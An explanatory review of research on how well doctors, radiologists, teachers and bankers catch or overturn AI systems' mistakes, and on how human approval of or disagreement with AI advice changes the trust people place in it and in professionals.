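A patient who wants a doctor's view of a chatbot's recommendation will often show it to the doctor, who then sees the chatbot's answer before judging the case. In studies of this arrangement, reviewers caught anything from a few percent of an AI system's mistakes to nearly all of them. How many they caught seems to depend more on the kind of mistake than on whether they knew an AI had made it. Reviewers also overturned some correct recommendations.

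### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening is the closest real test, because many health services had a second person check every case long before AI. In double reading, two trained readers each decide from a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, another reader or a small group makes the final decision, which is called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall.

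Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) report in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* that double reading with arbitration finds 6–15% more cancers while keeping recalls low. The second opinion isn't always independent, though. At all seven sites they studied, in Britain and Hungary, the first reader worked alone but the second could see the first reader's opinion.

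Health services are interested in AI because they are short of readers. Sharma and her co-authors estimated that an AI system could take over the second reading and cut human workload by 30–45%. They simulated arbitration using decisions that people had made years earlier without AI, so their results can't show how a reader responds to an AI's verdict. Two studies from 2026 tested this directly.

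### Second readers who follow an AI

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five other radiologists and a commercial AI system had already read the same mammograms. For each case, the researchers randomly decided whether the second reader saw marks from the AI or from one of the five radiologists. They also randomly decided whether to reveal the source. All the marks were plain boxes, so they looked the same. The second reader could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones, and made the final decision.

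The researchers scored each breast separately, which gave 1,760 double readings. This table combines first readings by the AI and by radiologists:

| First reading | Number | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 38% |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 49% |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 4% |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 6% |

Overall, second readers corrected 48% of the wrong first readings and overturned 5% of the right ones. They fixed 213 readings and spoiled 68.

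The final decision was right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% of the time when a radiologist did. But after the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right, second readers had about twice the odds of a correct final decision when the first reading came from the AI. For example, if they corrected 40% of another radiologist's mistakes, twice the odds would mean correcting 57% of the AI's.

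These two results fit together because the AI gave the second readers many more false alarms to deal with:

| | Radiologist first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy breasts flagged by the first reader | 15.5% | 28.5% |
| Healthy breasts flagged after the second reading | 16.4% | 20.5% |
| Cancers found by the first reader | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| Cancers found after the second reading | 90.7% | 85.2% |

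After an AI reading, the second reader removed many false alarms but found few extra cancers. After a radiologist's reading, the second reader found extra cancers but did not reduce the total number of false alarms. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but might have missed more cancers.

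Sossavi and colleagues think that radiologists examined the AI's marks more critically than a colleague's. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers reversed 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign lumps. Radiologists may seldom mark the large deposits as suspicious themselves. The statistical model accounts for whether the first reading was right, but not for how obvious a mistake was.

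Second readers made more corrections when they were told who had done the first reading, which is better evidence of extra scrutiny. The rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%, apparently as a share of all readings rather than of mistakes. The researchers chose at random when to reveal the source, so easier mistakes are unlikely to explain the rise.

Scrutiny also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked as first reader, roughly one in twelve of the cancers it found. They never dismissed a cancer that another radiologist had marked.

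The rates themselves may not apply to ordinary screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a screening programme, so the readers had reason to be unusually alert. They also lacked the women's earlier mammograms, which would normally help them rule out false alarms.

### Arbitrators who overrule an AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, came closer to everyday practice. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google. Pairs of readers, drawn from a group of 22, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. For comparison, they did the same for the original pairs of human readers. They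 arbitrated 8,732 cases in total.

After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. The one with AI found 49.2% of cancers and the one with two humans found 48.0%. Both figures look low because the researchers also counted cancers that were diagnosed up to about three years later. Each arrangement correctly cleared about 97% of the women without cancer. Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings, the researchers estimated that total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

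The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recommendations (74%) to recall a woman who didn't have cancer. They also overruled 93 recommendations to recall a woman who had cancer or later developed it. They therefore avoided about 25 unnecessary recalls for each correct recall lost, which would be worthwhile only if missing a chance to find a cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

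Most of the 93 were difficult cases. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers, while 28 caused symptoms before the next screening and 52 turned up at that screening, three years later. In the whole study, the AI had recalled about 105 women whose cancers appeared only later, through symptoms or at the next screening, and the arbitrators overruled it for 80 of them. They overruled its false alarms at almost the same rate, roughly three quarters, so for these women arbitration hardly separated the AI's correct recalls from its mistaken ones.

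The arbitrators had some good reasons to doubt those warnings. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who sees healthy tissue in the marked area and dismisses the warning has judged the evidence correctly, even if a tumour later appears elsewhere. But in 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer.

Earlier mammograms may have contributed too. Three quarters of the women in the 93 cases had them, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. The AI did not use these images, but the arbitrators could see them, and tissue that looks the same as it did three years ago is reassuring. The AI's false marks, which averaged 1.27 per case in the 93 cases, may also have distracted the arbitrators. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable when earlier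 images existed, and 12 said it marked too many calcium deposits.

As a result, most of the AI's early warnings were lost in arbitration. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together had flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared later, compared with about a seventh for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were roughly 8% and 6%, no longer a notable difference.

### Mistakes that the reviewer shares

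Arbitration can begin only after someone disagrees, so if the AI and the first human reader both miss a disease, the case usually gets no further review. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul.

Three retina specialists had each labelled the photographs for three diseases without seeing the AI's output or one another's labels. The team then simulated a workflow in which the AI and one specialist read each photograph, and a second specialist settled any disagreements. The result is the same as a majority vote, so an AI mistake stands unless both specialists disagree with it.

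Arbitration corrects an AI miss only if both specialists recognise the disease. If each does so with probability p, and their errors are independent, arbitration corrects p² of the AI's misses, or 49% when p is 70%. The value of p is likely to be low, because photographs the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | Cases missed by the AI and corrected |
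|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 64–94% | 3–30% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% | 46–54% |
| Blocked retinal vein | 99.6–100% | 0 or 1 of 2 |

The ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists. For all three diseases, specialists were much better at removing false alarms than at finding what the AI had missed.

The specialists disagreed most about macular degeneration, which damages central vision. One diagnosed it in 7.8% of photographs and another in 17.4%, while the agreed figure was 14.2%. When the two who diagnosed it least often worked with the AI, the workflow found 84.2% of cases, compared with 92.9% for the AI alone. They had outvoted the AI on about a tenth of the cases it had correctly flagged. When the specialist who diagnosed it most often replaced the one who diagnosed it least often, the workflow found 95.0%.

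VUNO, which makes the AI system, employs some of the researchers. The simulation also shows what reviewers can do when nobody has influenced them, but a doctor who sees a chatbot's recommendation before examining the patient may find less.

### Reviewers misled by an AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the best-known demonstration in radiology, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten of these supplied ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

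| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and departed from the right ones at about the same rate.

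These catch rates are far lower than the 74% of false recalls that Warren and colleagues' arbitrators overruled. One possible reason is that a rating on a scale is harder to check than a box around a harmless calcium deposit. Another is that Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas Sossavi and colleagues had given their second readers a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical errors. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. The suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong much more often than those of systems in clinical use, so it shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in practice.

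An AI can mislead a reviewer by failing to mark a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the NHS, Britain's public health service, examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result fits the pattern in the eye and breast studies. A reviewer can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but finding a missed tumour means searching the whole image after the AI has implied that it is clear.

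Training doctors to be critical of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered answers, and the other half received answers that the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

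| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Main diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The trial's published summary does not report how often the physicians caught wrong advice. But if both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, and the cases were about equally difficult, the second row implies that physicians got the main diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, compared with about 90% otherwise. Some of that 62% would have come from physicians who never looked at the advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because it had no group without AI.

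### Correcting an AI's figures

Much everyday checking of AI output is duller than medical review, where reviewers know a mistake could harm someone, and finding an error may mean extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking in *Bias in the Loop*, with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures, based on errors that real language models had made. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the rest also had to correct them.

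People who had to supply the right figure caught fewer of the AI's errors than people who only had to mark errors, as would be expected if some of them accepted doubtful figures to save effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, perhaps because some looked for the right answer and found that the AI's figure was correct. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68% for people who had to supply the right figure and 66% for the others, and there was no effect on accuracy in a model that accounted for other differences.

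Whether the extra work of objecting is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. If missing a wrong recommendation is much worse than changing a correct one, as with drug doses, a form that makes reviewers justify every objection is a bad idea even if it leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

The type of error had a much larger effect. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, such as the wrong year. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table, the AI's figure was right but appeared wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Non-specialists checking a chatbot's medical or legal advice would probably be less likely to notice a misapplied rule than a wrong date or a misquoted price.

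A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not clearly make people more careful, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference. People who had expressed more negative views of AI a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

But sceptical people had an unusual advantage here, because the researchers scored them on seven figures, four of which were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure without reading it would have been right more than half the time. With an AI that is nearly always right, the same habit would mostly lead people to reject correct figures.

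### Teachers and wrong grades

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether reviewers treat an AI's mistake differently from a colleague's identical mistake. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one student exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. A note beside each of the student's five answers showed whether it was correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade, which was 8 for students with four correct answers and 2 for students with one.

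The researchers measured how far each teacher's new grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| | Grade attributed to a colleague | Grade attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original grade too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Original grade too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers removed about 54% of the error on average if it was labeled as a colleague's and 47% if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label left 0.3 points more error, equal to 22% of the average error that remained under the colleague label. When a grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

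Teachers left much of the grading error in place whoever had supposedly made it, even though they had a list of right and wrong answers. Some may have disagreed that the grade should depend only on the number of correct answers, but the result held when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point. The paper does not report how many teachers fully corrected the error. The experiment also included no correctly graded exercises, so it can't show how often teachers would have changed a fair grade to an unfair one.

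Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI seem competent, and attribute much of the effect to this. Their data fit that explanation poorly, because teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading the exercise, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the grade they had just given.

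Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers correct bad advice more when it is labeled as coming from an AI. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists corrected an AI's mistakes more readily than a colleague's, while the teachers corrected an AI's harsh grades less fully than a human's. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, bad advice affected doctors' diagnoses about equally under either label. Reviewers who know that an AI raises many false alarms have a good reason to check it closely. The teachers had no such information about the grading system and had to rely on a general impression of AI.

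### When overruling the AI makes decisions worse

People who worry about automation bias tend to assume that a reviewer should overrule the AI more often. That is only sometimes true. For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of a review on accuracy is

change in accuracy = (AI's error rate × share of its errors corrected) − (AI's accuracy × share of its right answers overturned)

As an AI improves, the first term shrinks and the second grows, because the reviewer has fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. Sossavi and colleagues' second readers corrected 48% of wrong first readings and overturned 5% of right ones. If a reviewer kept those rates whatever the AI's accuracy, the results would be:

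| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 75% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 92% |
| 99% | 94% |

A reviewer like this improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in ten. In practice, reviewers would probably overturn fewer answers once they learned how accurate the AI was, and some of its remaining errors might be easier or harder to catch. But if the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors has to leave at least 99.5% of its right answers alone to avoid lowering accuracy. As with a human veto, lower overall accuracy may still be acceptable if the errors the reviewer catches are much more serious than the ones the reviewer adds.

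Doctors who consult a language model can do much worse than the model alone. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, those with only conventional resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions and never received GPT-4's best answer.

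In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions tended to improve accuracy when the AI was confident and reduce it when the AI was uncertain.

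The researchers found two mistakes in how the radiologists used the predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image, an error called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the AI or a radiologist decide a case alone than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help.

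The clinical history, by contrast, did improve the radiologists' assessments. The AI did not have it, so a radiologist who used it could add something new. But extra information doesn't guarantee that an objection is right. The arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study had earlier mammograms that the AI did not use, which may be partly why they dismissed some of its correct warnings.

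## How human approval makes AI advice more persuasive

A reviewer who misses an AI system's mistake also gives it human approval. A house buyer will probably be more willing to sign if her surveyor agrees with the system's valuation than if she has only the system's figure. How much more willing she should be depends on how the surveyor reached the same answer.

### What approval should do to confidence

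Approval from a reviewer or a chatbot is little evidence that an answer is right if they would have approved a wrong answer too. Suppose an AI system is right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and a patient asks a doctor about its answer. The doctor might judge the case without seeing that answer, also be right 80% of the time, and make errors independently of the system. Or the doctor might start from the system's answer, like the second readers in the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, who kept 95% of the right first readings and 52% of the wrong ones. At worst, the doctor might accept right and wrong answers about equally often, as Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists did.

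| What the doctor does | Approves when the AI is right | Approves when the AI is wrong | Chance that the AI is right once the doctor approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Starts from the AI's answer and checks it | 95% | 52% | 88% |
| Mostly goes along with the AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A doctor who starts by checking the AI's answer approves 86 recommendations in 100, compared with 68 for a doctor who judges independently. So a patient who shows her doctor the chatbot's answer is more likely to get approval, but that approval should reassure her less. She usually can't tell whether the doctor started from the AI's answer or judged independently. Even a doctor who never saw the answer may tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, which would lower the 94% chance that an independently approved answer is right.

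### Bankers who had the final say

In 2021 one of Germany's largest savings banks was considering offering its customers a new way to invest, by lending to individual borrowers. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used this plan to test whether customers follow AI advice more closely when a banker has the final say over it.

The team trained a neural network on more than a million past loans. It predicted defaults from seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, and was correct for 73% of the loans held back for testing. Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, choosing one of seven risk levels and recommending for or against investing. They did this once alone and once after seeing the AI's risk level. To motivate them, the team picked two of each banker's answers at random and paid €10 for a correct recommendation.

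The bankers adjusted their judgments toward the AI's but didn't simply copy them. Their final risk levels still differed from the AI's by almost one level on average, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. The bankers' final advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that when a banker's recommendation differed from the AI's, the banker was right slightly less than half the time.

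### Customers who trusted the banker

Research assistants then recruited 137 customers at two branches, and the team kept 130 of them in the analysis. For each of ten real past loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep. They made a decision, received advice and decided again. At least one customer in ten would win a draw that paid the outcome of one of their decisions in real money.

The team randomly assigned customers to three groups. One received the AI's advice, and the other two received advice from a banker, but only one of those was told that the banker had worked with the AI. For each loan, both banker groups received the conclusion that bankers had reached most often after seeing the AI's risk level. This advice differed from the AI's on two of the ten loans, where the bankers had corrected one mistake and introduced another, so the AI and the bankers were each right about seven.

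Yang and colleagues measured whether customers' final decisions matched the advice they received. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched the advice when customers knew a banker had worked with the AI, compared with 68% when the advice came from the AI alone. The difference in the table is adjusted for customers' first decisions and for differences in the advice.

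| Loans | Extra matching decisions when a banker worked with the AI | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 15.5 percentage points | 6 to 25 |
| Higher risk | 21.3 points | 10 to 33 |
| Lower risk | 9.4 points | −3 to 22 |

The team treats a high risk level as a sign that customers were uncertain, and concludes that a banker's involvement matters most when people are unsure. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The banker's effect was about 12 points larger for higher-risk loans than for lower-risk ones, with a margin of error of about 17 points if the two estimates are treated as independent. High risk also tended to go with advice not to invest, so the banker may have made customers more willing to keep their money rather than to risk it.

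Customers who thought the banker had worked without AI followed the advice about five points more often than those who knew about the AI, but the difference was not significant. Customers seem to have responded to the banker's presence rather than to the idea that a banker and an AI together would give better advice than either alone.

### Comfort and beliefs about accuracy

The bank experiment left another explanation possible. Customers whose advice involved the AI had read how accurate it was, while those with only a banker had read about the banker's experience and financial interest in their success. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran a more closely controlled experiment online, using the same ten loans. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed data from 87. Everyone received the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Half read that the advice came from an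 AI, and the other half read that it came from a banker working with an AI.

Decisions matched the advice 71% of the time with the banker and 65% of the time without. After adjustment, the difference was seven percentage points, about half as large as in the bank.

Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed how accurate an AI, a banker, and a banker with an AI would be, but their guesses did not explain the difference. On average, they thought a banker would be right less than 70% of the time. The banker's involvement raised what the researchers call emotional trust, or comfort in relying on the advisor, among people who had been unsure of their first decisions. People with more emotional trust also followed the advice more. This added trust accounted for an increase of about four points in following the advice among the less certain participants and no increase among the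 more certain.

Yang and colleagues conclude that emotional trust is the main reason a banker's involvement makes AI advice more persuasive, but their data support a smaller role. When they added emotional trust to their model, the average effect of the banker fell only from 7.1 points to 5.9. Participants also rated their trust after making their final decisions, so some may have felt more trust because they had already followed the advice. Their answers to the questions about trust in the advisor's competence were not very consistent with one another, which would make an effect of competence harder to detect. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people follow advice more when a banker is involved, even if they have read that the advice is no more accurate.

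The person who approves AI advice may not need expertise to make it more persuasive. Most people's romantic partners know no more about investing than they do. Yet according to PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, people in experiments with hypothetical investments accepted a partner's advice about as often when an AI had assisted the partner as when the partner had advised alone.

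### When the approved advice is wrong

The bank's customers gained from following the banker. Yang and colleagues estimate that a banker's involvement raised final payoffs by 45%, but they analysed the logarithm of payoffs, which gives heavy weight to avoiding near-total losses. For example, if total losses fell from 20% to 12% of decisions and every other decision left the customer with €100, this method would give a figure of about 45%, even though the average payoff would rise by only 10%.

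They gained because the advice was right more often than it was wrong. If a banker's involvement makes people follow right and wrong advice more by the same amount, then

change in the share of good decisions = extra share who follow the advice × (2 × accuracy of the advice − 1)

If people follow advice 15.5 percentage points more often and the advice is right 70% of the time, the share of good decisions rises by about six points. The share doesn't change if the advice is right half the time, and it falls by about six points if the advice is right 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn that human involvement could lead people to rely too much on poor advice, though they did not vary the quality of the advice to test this.

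Even when the advice is generally good, the gain is only an average, and customers who received one of the three wrong recommendations would have been better off ignoring the banker. If the effect is largest when people are unsure, approval is also most persuasive to the people least able to notice a mistake. A patient who can't judge a recommendation to have an operation may find a doctor's approval decisive, even if the doctor has only glanced at the chatbot's reasoning.

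### When an AI disagrees with the doctor

When an AI gives the second opinion, its verdict also affects what people think of the human. *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 135 US adults had an online stress-management session with "Dr. Alex", a language model acting as a doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered to consult an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed.

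Disagreement between the AI and the doctor made the medical question seem more uncertain, which lowered participants' trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but made the doctor seem lazier. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, instead links laziness to disagreement, which contradicts the paper's abstract. The effects depended on how human the doctor seemed, and disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans. No human doctor took part in the experiment, so the results may not apply when an AI contradicts a doctor the patient has known for years.

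Some loss of trust in the doctor would be reasonable, because a disagreement between two good advisors makes it more likely that the doctor is wrong. But the direction of the disagreement also seems to matter. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung cancer scan. In three of the four versions, a radiologist judged the risk of cancer low and advised another scan in six months. Participants rated their agreement with this advice at 4.57 out of 6 when there was no AI, and 4.55 when an AI agreed. When the AI saw a higher risk and recommended more tests immediately, agreement with the radiologist fell to 4.01. In the fourth version, the radiologist recommended the immediate tests and the AI advised waiting. Agreement with the radiologist was 4.63, no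 lower than when there was no disagreement.

Participants were also less likely to recommend the radiologist who advised less testing than the AI did. Their caution makes some sense, because a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary scan. Still, the radiologist gave the same advice in three versions, and participants thought less of the radiologist only when an AI recommended more testing. The AI's agreement didn't improve their opinion of the radiologist, whereas in the Penn State experiment it made the doctor's recommendation more credible.

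Agreement between AI and doctors may increase trust in doctors outside experiments. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) surveyed 546 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms and had also seen a doctor in the previous six months. Those who reported more validation of their diagnoses also reported slightly more trust in doctors. The survey can't show which came first, and people who already trust doctors may be more inclined to see the AI and the doctor as agreeing.

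People can also lose trust in an advisor when an AI corrects the advisor's mistake in time. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues' *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with an academic advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course, then found the mistake in a rule book or by asking an AI, or the AI flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who had seen a mistake trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use that advisor again. The AI gained no significant trust for catching the mistake. The drop in trust in the advisor tended to be smaller when an AI was involved, but the difference was not significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences.

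### Advisors whose clients also ask an AI

Human advisors may also object when clients compare their advice with an AI's. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 people. Participants in the first experiment had experience as advisors. In the other three, members of the public imagined advising on travel, finance or nutrition. All participants read about a client who had received their advice and then consulted either an AI or another human advisor.

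Participants were less motivated to keep working with the client who had consulted an AI, and rated that client as less competent and less warm. They reacted this way even when the client had used the AI only for background information or to complement the human's advice. Spassova and Palmeira attribute the reaction to advisors feeling insulted, because they consider AI much inferior to themselves and resent being put in the same category.

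Monash University's *Revealed* describes one scenario in which a client spent an hour with a travel agent and then booked through an AI agent instead. The travel agent lost the sale, which is worse than a client asking for a second opinion. The comparison group's client also booked elsewhere, with a human, so the lost sale doesn't explain the difference between the groups. But the lost sale does make the scenario a poor match for a patient who asks a chatbot a few questions and then returns to the same doctor. Participants were also predicting their own motivation in an imagined job, and an offended professional may still give careful advice.

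### Reasons to keep a disagreement quiet

None of these experiments measured whether people avoid asking for a dissenting opinion or whether advisors avoid giving one, but some plausibly would. A radiologist who expects to lose a patient's confidence by recommending fewer tests than an AI has a reason to order the extra tests. If many did so, patients would seldom avoid unnecessary tests and treatment by getting a second opinion, which is one reason to get one. An advisor who has seen colleagues lose clients after an AI corrected them might also check with an AI first and stay close to its answer.

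Disagreeing with a chatbot also takes a doctor work. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points out that when a patient arrives convinced of a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, the doctor has to find the right one and then talk the patient out of the wrong one. Agreeing is quicker, particularly near the end of a short appointment, but that this makes doctors agree more often is another inference.

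Clients may hesitate to tell a professional that they have asked an AI, or may not seek the professional's view at all. Spassova thinks that, for now, clients do better not to mention the AI, especially to a new advisor, in order to protect the relationship. Not mentioning it would also keep the advisor from starting with the AI's answer, but the advisor then couldn't respond to the AI's reasons, some of which may be good.

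### Professionals who consult AI themselves

Even if a client doesn't mention an AI's advice, a professional's opinion may not be independent of AI, because the professional may have asked one too. EMARKETER, a market research company, cites an American Medical Association figure that 66% of physicians use AI in their practices, though much of that use could be for paperwork rather than diagnosis. Madanay and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 33% of responding members of the American College of Radiology said they used AI. Neither figure measures how often doctors ask an AI about a patient's particular question.

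Doctors also have a reason not to mention using AI. In the US experiment *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, mentioning a doctor's use of AI lowered people's trust in the doctor and their intention to seek help. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI. Adding AI therefore seems to make a doctor less persuasive, even though adding a banker made AI advice more persuasive in the German experiment. If doctors don't disclose that they use AI, a patient might take her doctor's agreement with a chatbot as independent support even when the doctor has asked a similar model.

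The loss of trust may depend on what the AI does and when. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, had people in Germany imagine visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when an AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. In the second, with 570 people, when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor assessed the images first, the reduction was about 0.18 points and not statistically significant. Several participants wrote that they wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. So some people distinguish an independent opinion from one that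 began with the AI, at least when a description makes the difference plain.

Direct evidence that AI makes professionals' opinions more alike is scarce. Yang and colleagues found that the bankers' assessments moved closer to the AI's once the bankers saw its risk levels. They didn't measure whether the assessments also moved closer to one another, but that usually happens when people all move toward the same figure.

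British GPs gave a cancer risk algorithm an average weight of 0.54, which shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two GPs put a patient's risk at 10% and 40%, the algorithm's estimate is 20%, and each GP gives it that weight. Their final estimates would be about 15% and 29%, narrowing the gap between them from 30 points to 14. Real GPs varied much more than this. But if the patient's true risk is 40%, the GP who was right has moved 11 points away from it, and a patient who consults both doctors will hear them agree more closely than they would have without the algorithm.

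## How to arrange a second opinion so that it corrects errors

If two doctors have both already seen the same algorithm's estimate, their opinions are not fully independent. A patient can partly prevent this by choosing what to tell each advisor and when. Hospitals, courts and companies can likewise decide whether their staff see an AI system's answer before or after forming a view, and who makes the final decision when the two conflict.

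### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest arrangement is to have people commit to a judgement before the AI's answer appears. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people from Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating from an invented AI system, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. About half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their judgement first.

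In the case the AI got wrong, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's. But most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it. At that step, only 43% of them chose the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group.

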